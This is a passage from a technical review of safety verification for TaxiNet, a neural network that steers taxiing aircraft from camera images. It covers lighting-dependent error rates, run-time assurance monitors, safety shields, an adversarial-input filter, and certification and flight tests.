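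The check rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images, or 17.9%. On the rest, the network chose the right CTE band 65.8% of the time, up from 62.4%, and the right HE band 76% of the time, up from 70%. The path above requires two mistakes in a row, so these gains compound and lower its probability from about 1% to about 0.4%.

The calculation assumes that the 11,108 images represent what the aircraft will meet, and that conditions do not drift away from those in the images. The team also computed confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but these cannot correct for a set that leaves out conditions such as heavy rain. The interval calculation was much slower than PRISM and could not get past four steps in two hours.

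The model also treats errors as independent. It draws the CTE and HE estimates separately and draws new ones at every step. But a shadow or dim light that causes one bad estimate is likely still there a second later, so the second mistaken turn could be much more likely than 3.7%. Similarly, after an image is rejected, a new one taken from almost the same place may well fail the check too. The model's very low chance of aborting, around one in a million over four steps, depends on the assumption of independence.

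### Separate tables for bright and dark

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) relaxed part of this assumption by splitting Boeing's images into bright and dark sets. The network chose the correct heading band for 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centered and straight in the dark, the network estimated "centered but pointing left" 621 times and the correct answer 499 times. In bright light, the counts were 44 and 964. Most of the mistaken right turns in the two-step example therefore come from dark images.

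The researchers built a separate Markov chain for each kind of light, this time counting CTE and HE errors together, and ran each one for 20 steps. They also ran a pooled version that, like the earlier analysis, mixes bright and dark images at random from step to step. The table gives the highest probability of exceeding the 8 m or 35° limit when the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting centered and straight.

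| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of breaking a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. It doesn't describe any real trip, because the light doesn't switch at random between bright and dark while a plane taxis. Watson and colleagues say that all of these probabilities should be "taken with a grain of salt" because the model is so coarse, but the gap between bright and dark is too large to be explained by coarseness. The gap also fits the early-morning failures that Fremont and colleagues found in simulation with a different version of the network.

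Within each lighting condition, the model still samples a new error at every step, so glare or a shadow that lasts several seconds would need its own table.

An operator may not know in advance how the light will change, so Watson and colleagues also derived a limit for bright and dark periods in any order. For a suitable range of starting conditions, the probability of failure over k periods of 20 steps is at most

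1 − (1 − 0.306)^k

This limit reaches 84% after five periods, which is too high to support a safety claim. If the light stays bright and the aircraft starts well placed, the same method gives 0.01 instead of 0.306, and the limit after five periods is about 5%.

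## Run-time monitoring and certification

An aircraft can taxi safely using an unproven network if another part of the system catches the network's errors in time. Engineers call this run-time assurance. The network steers while simpler programs track the aircraft's position, and a switch slows or stops the aircraft when it gets into danger. Developers verify those programs and the switch instead of the network.

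ASTM F3269, an industry standard, describes this arrangement for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to verify. Cofer explains that if the US aviation regulator accepts the monitors, developers could keep changing the network without certifying the whole aircraft again. The arrangement would also get around DO-178C's requirement that software do nothing unintended. The network might still behave in unintended ways, but this could not affect safety.

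### The Collins demonstration

In the program's first phase, Collins Aerospace and its partners built such a system on Boeing's "Deep Taxi" platform. It had to keep the aircraft on the runway and avoid stopping there unnecessarily. Three monitors estimate CTE without using the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity readings from a GPS receiver. The system prefers this estimate.
- The computer vision monitor finds the centerline in the camera image with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS fails or has the larger error, and its estimates also correct the GPS position.
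- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best estimate of the other two. The system uses it only when both are unavailable.

The corrections matter because errors accumulate. In one minute, a steady error of 0.05 m/s in sideways velocity moves the estimated position by 3 m, and a steady error of 0.01 m/s² in acceleration moves it by 18 m. Inertial sensors of that quality could therefore only be relied on for short periods between corrections.

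A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt, based on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which can make a full stop unnecessary. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, and helps determine when the aircraft can return to normal speed.

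The team produced the selector and the manager by formal synthesis, in which a tool generates a program from a precise specification and a proof that the program meets it. The proof covers only the decision logic, so a correct selector will still choose a wrong position if the GPS monitor gives it with high confidence.

The team deliberately tested the system with badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and run at 16:00, and another was trained only on afternoon images and run at 12:00. In both tests the system intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer's slides give neither failure rates nor a count of unnecessary stops, so the tests show that the system can work but not how reliably. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) also presents the system as a demonstration of what such technologies could do.

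DARPA reports that a small aircraft, tested in the first phase with methods from several teams, stopped when its camera feed was noisy or obscured and steered around an obstacle in its path.

### Why keep the network?

The monitors estimate the aircraft's position but don't steer it because, according to the Collins team, the network is responsible for performance and the monitors for safety. Safety requires less accurate estimates than performance does. Suppose a monitor's estimate can be off by 3 m and the runway's edge is 10 m from the centerline. Any aircraft that the monitor places within 7 m of the centerline is certainly on the runway, but the same monitor could not hold the aircraft to Boeing's 1.5 m limit.

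This answer is weaker when GPS is accurate enough to steer by. The network is most useful when GPS is poor or missing, but then the system has also lost its preferred monitor. Safety soon depends on the computer vision monitor, which relies on the same centerline as the network. Dim light, or a runway crossing that hides the markings, could cause both to fail at once.

In his slides, Cofer raises the related question of whether engineers can build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for a GPS monitor, but computer vision is harder. Engineers can trace its code to requirements, but they would still need a mathematical description of every possible runway image to prove that it finds the centerline in all weather.

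Stopping is not always safe either, because an aircraft that halts on an active runway obstructs other traffic. A monitor with many false alarms therefore adds a hazard.

### Setting the monitor's thresholds

In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (2022), He, Schumann and Yu, from NASA, the contractor KBR and Boeing, use simulations to determine how large an error should trigger an alarm. Their system, Autonomous Centerline Tracking, also steers using a network that estimates CTE and HE from a wing camera's images.

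The analysis tool SYSAI fits a statistical model to simulated runs, then picks new runs close to the boundary between success and failure, where each run adds the most information. This saves a lot of time, because one trip down the runway takes about three minutes to simulate. A second tool, R2U2, checks whether the aircraft follows the rules derived from this analysis as it moves. If the aircraft breaks an important rule, a switch can change to a simpler way of estimating position, or stop the aircraft and call a remote operator.

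The researchers varied the aircraft's starting position and heading. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet (9 m) of the centerline, about half stayed within 40 feet (12 m), and all stayed within 50 feet (15 m). Other studies used limits of 8 m and 10 m, which are tighter than the 12 m limit here, so the success rates are not comparable.

With the 40-foot limit, results were satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) uses this kind of finding to set a rule that the system may operate only from 9 am to 2:30 pm. The same paper reports that performance drops after 2 pm, so the permitted period seems half an hour too long.

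Many of the rules include a duration, because an alarm for every brief error would stop the aircraft too often. One example rule raises an alarm when a heading error of more than 10° lasts about ten seconds. In that time, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s and pointing 10° away from the centerline drifts 8.7 m, so another rule would have to raise an alarm sooner.

The statistical analysis helps most clearly with dirt on the camera lens. He and colleagues placed a black square at different points in the image and mapped where it caused failures. The square was harmless in many places but dangerous near the horizon and especially near the front wheel. The monitor compares any dirt's location with this map, so it can ignore a harmless spot that a simpler check would treat as a failure. The map depends on how the network was trained, so engineers would need to redo it after retraining.

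He and Schumann later added a second network. It performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt, so the system switches to it when dirt appears in certain areas. The system also switches between the networks according to which side of the centerline the aircraft is on. It determines the side from a network's own CTE estimate, so a large error in that estimate could also cause it to select the wrong network.

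Thresholds can also come from a safety analysis of the whole system. In *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu (2024) describes replacing the network with a simpler model and finding conditions on the outputs that would keep the system safe. A monitor then checks the real network's outputs against those conditions.

### A probability instead of an alarm

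Asaadi and colleagues calculated the probability that the aircraft was within 2 m of the centerline, as a running measure of how much confidence the system deserves. They used a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates probabilities as new evidence arrives. The network divides the runway's width into nine bands and, for each band, combines the camera image, TaxiNet's CTE and HE estimates, the aircraft's previous position and a check for unusual images.

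The model also predicts two seconds ahead. The researchers based this period on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after passing the 2 m limit. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the system no longer treats taxiing as assured. It uses the probabilities to choose between continuing, slowing down and stopping. The researchers used engineering judgment to set the 30% threshold, aiming to maintain safety without stopping the aircraft too often.

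The researchers tested how well the model could tell whether the aircraft was inside or outside the limit, and compared it with simply trusting TaxiNet's CTE estimate. These are three of the tests, covering two differently trained versions of TaxiNet:

| Conditions | Method | Positions inside 2 m recognized | Positions outside 2 m caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 am | TaxiNet | 85% | 95% |
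| Clear, 7:30 am | Bayesian model | 100% | 100% |
| Clear, 11:45 am | TaxiNet | 100% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 am | Bayesian model | 98% | 80% |
| Overcast, 12:15 pm | TaxiNet | 100% | 1% |
| Overcast, 12:15 pm | Bayesian model | 80% | 99% |

Under the midday clouds, TaxiNet's estimates missed nearly every position outside the limit. The Bayesian model caught nearly all of them but gave false alarms for one in five safe positions. With several images a second, these false alarms could cause frequent stops.

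Much of the model's information comes from 280 decision trees that the researchers trained to estimate the aircraft's position from the image. The monitor is therefore partly a second learned component, so Cofer's question about whether monitors are easier to verify applies here too. Asaadi and colleagues argue that their model is simple enough for formal verification, but they leave the reliability of its software to future work.

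### Blocking unsafe steering

A shield intervenes more selectively, checking each steering action before the aircraft carries it out and blocking those that could lead to a failure. This is straightforward when the aircraft's position is known exactly. Recent work tries to keep some of the protection when the position comes from an unreliable neural network.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* has the network output a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. It uses a separate collection of labelled images to make the sets large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable for every state in the set. If the aircraft might be at either edge of the taxiway, there may be no acceptable action, and the aircraft is "stuck".

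The 95% guarantee holds only for images from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The researchers collected the labelled images by placing a vehicle at random positions, whereas a steered vehicle visits a different mix of positions. They left proving that the shield's actions are safe for future work. Their images came from a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, on a taxiway. In a probabilistic model based on those images, the 95% setting reduced failures and could let the vehicle complete more runs than a shield that relied on a single estimate. At 99% and above, the vehicle got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

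Scarbro and Mangal also use past estimates and actions. Their shield assigns a probability to each possible state and updates it at every step, using error rates from earlier TaxiNet research. Because those rates come from a limited number of images, the shield uses a confidence interval for each rate. It allows an action only if the probability that the action is safe is at least β, even for the least favorable rates in the intervals.

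If the true error rates lie within the intervals, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least

(βγ)^H

where γ is the lowest probability that an allowed action keeps the aircraft in the safe region when its state is known. In the taxiing model γ is 1. With β = 0.95 and 20 steps, the guarantee is 0.95^20, or only 36%.

Actual runs of the model did better than the guarantee but still performed poorly. For each method, the table shows the setting with the fewest failures over 200 runs of 20 steps each. The last two rows use the Turtlebot data.

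| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| History, single error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| History, intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Conformal (Turtlebot) | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| History, intervals (Turtlebot) | 32% | 46% | 22% |

A low failure rate is easy to achieve if the aircraft rarely moves. Intervals worked better than single error rates, but the calculation took at least a hundred times as long and was impractical on the two largest of the four test problems. The 25.5% figure is also the best of nine settings, each with an uncertainty of about three percentage points, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

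The shield's intervals account for the uncertainty of estimating error rates from a small sample, but they don't account for changes in the weather. Watson and colleagues found that the network misjudged heading far more often in dark images than in bright ones. If the intervals were calculated from both dark and bright images, the error rates on a dark day could fall outside them, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

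GUARDIAN, a filter by Rober and colleagues, defends against deliberate changes to the image. At each step, a verification tool calculates every estimate the network could have produced if an attacker had changed each pixel by up to 0.021. The filter adds the network's normal error to get a range of possible positions and headings. If the planned steering could take the aircraft from any of these into a state where leaving the runway might become unavoidable, the filter substitutes the steering that is safest in the worst case.

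GUARDIAN kept the aircraft on the runway under the simulated attack that had driven an unprotected aircraft off it. At one point the range of possible positions extended past the runway's edge, and the filter commanded the sharpest allowed right turn. The researchers also simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the attacked images, and all stayed on the runway. Each step took 0.032 seconds on a desktop computer, fast enough for ten images a second, but the network was very small.

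The guarantee covers an entire run, but it requires a known limit on the network's error for unaltered images. Rober and colleagues propose to establish this limit by calibration after training, but testing on a set of images can't show that it holds for every view of the runway. The proof also requires the range of possible states to stay small enough that steering in one direction helps in every dangerous state, and the system has to check this as it runs.

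### Certification and aircraft tests

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021. It covers the lowest level of automation, in which the system assists a person, so an aircraft that taxis without a pilot would go beyond it. He and Schumann based their analysis on the guidance's objectives. Under these, a developer should, among other things, define the conditions for which the training data were collected and give measurable guarantees of how well the network performs on new data. If the evidence about the network is insufficient, the developer should add ways to reduce the risk, and He and Schumann's monitoring rules serve this purpose.

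However, He and Schumann say that complete certification requires all of the objectives, not just monitoring. This is more demanding than the Collins approach, in which the safety case depends on the monitors and the network can remain unproven.

Early in 2025, Boeing tested two technologies for automated taxiing on a full-size aircraft, a Cessna Caravan, at Moffett Federal Airfield in California (Boeing, 2025). "Digital taxi" sends the aircraft taxiing instructions, which controllers now give by voice, as text and maps. "Auto taxi" combines those instructions with sensor data to steer the aircraft. According to NASA, which hosted the tests, the aircraft followed the digital instructions to the runway without further input from the pilot.

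Neither organization mentions TaxiNet or explains how the aircraft located itself, so the tests are not evidence about the network. The airfield was quiet, and the team simulated normal airport traffic digitally. Pilots stayed on board, and Boeing intends for pilots to monitor auto taxi constantly, as they monitor an autopilot in flight. Boeing plans more laboratory and field tests and may later try the system on a commercial jetliner.
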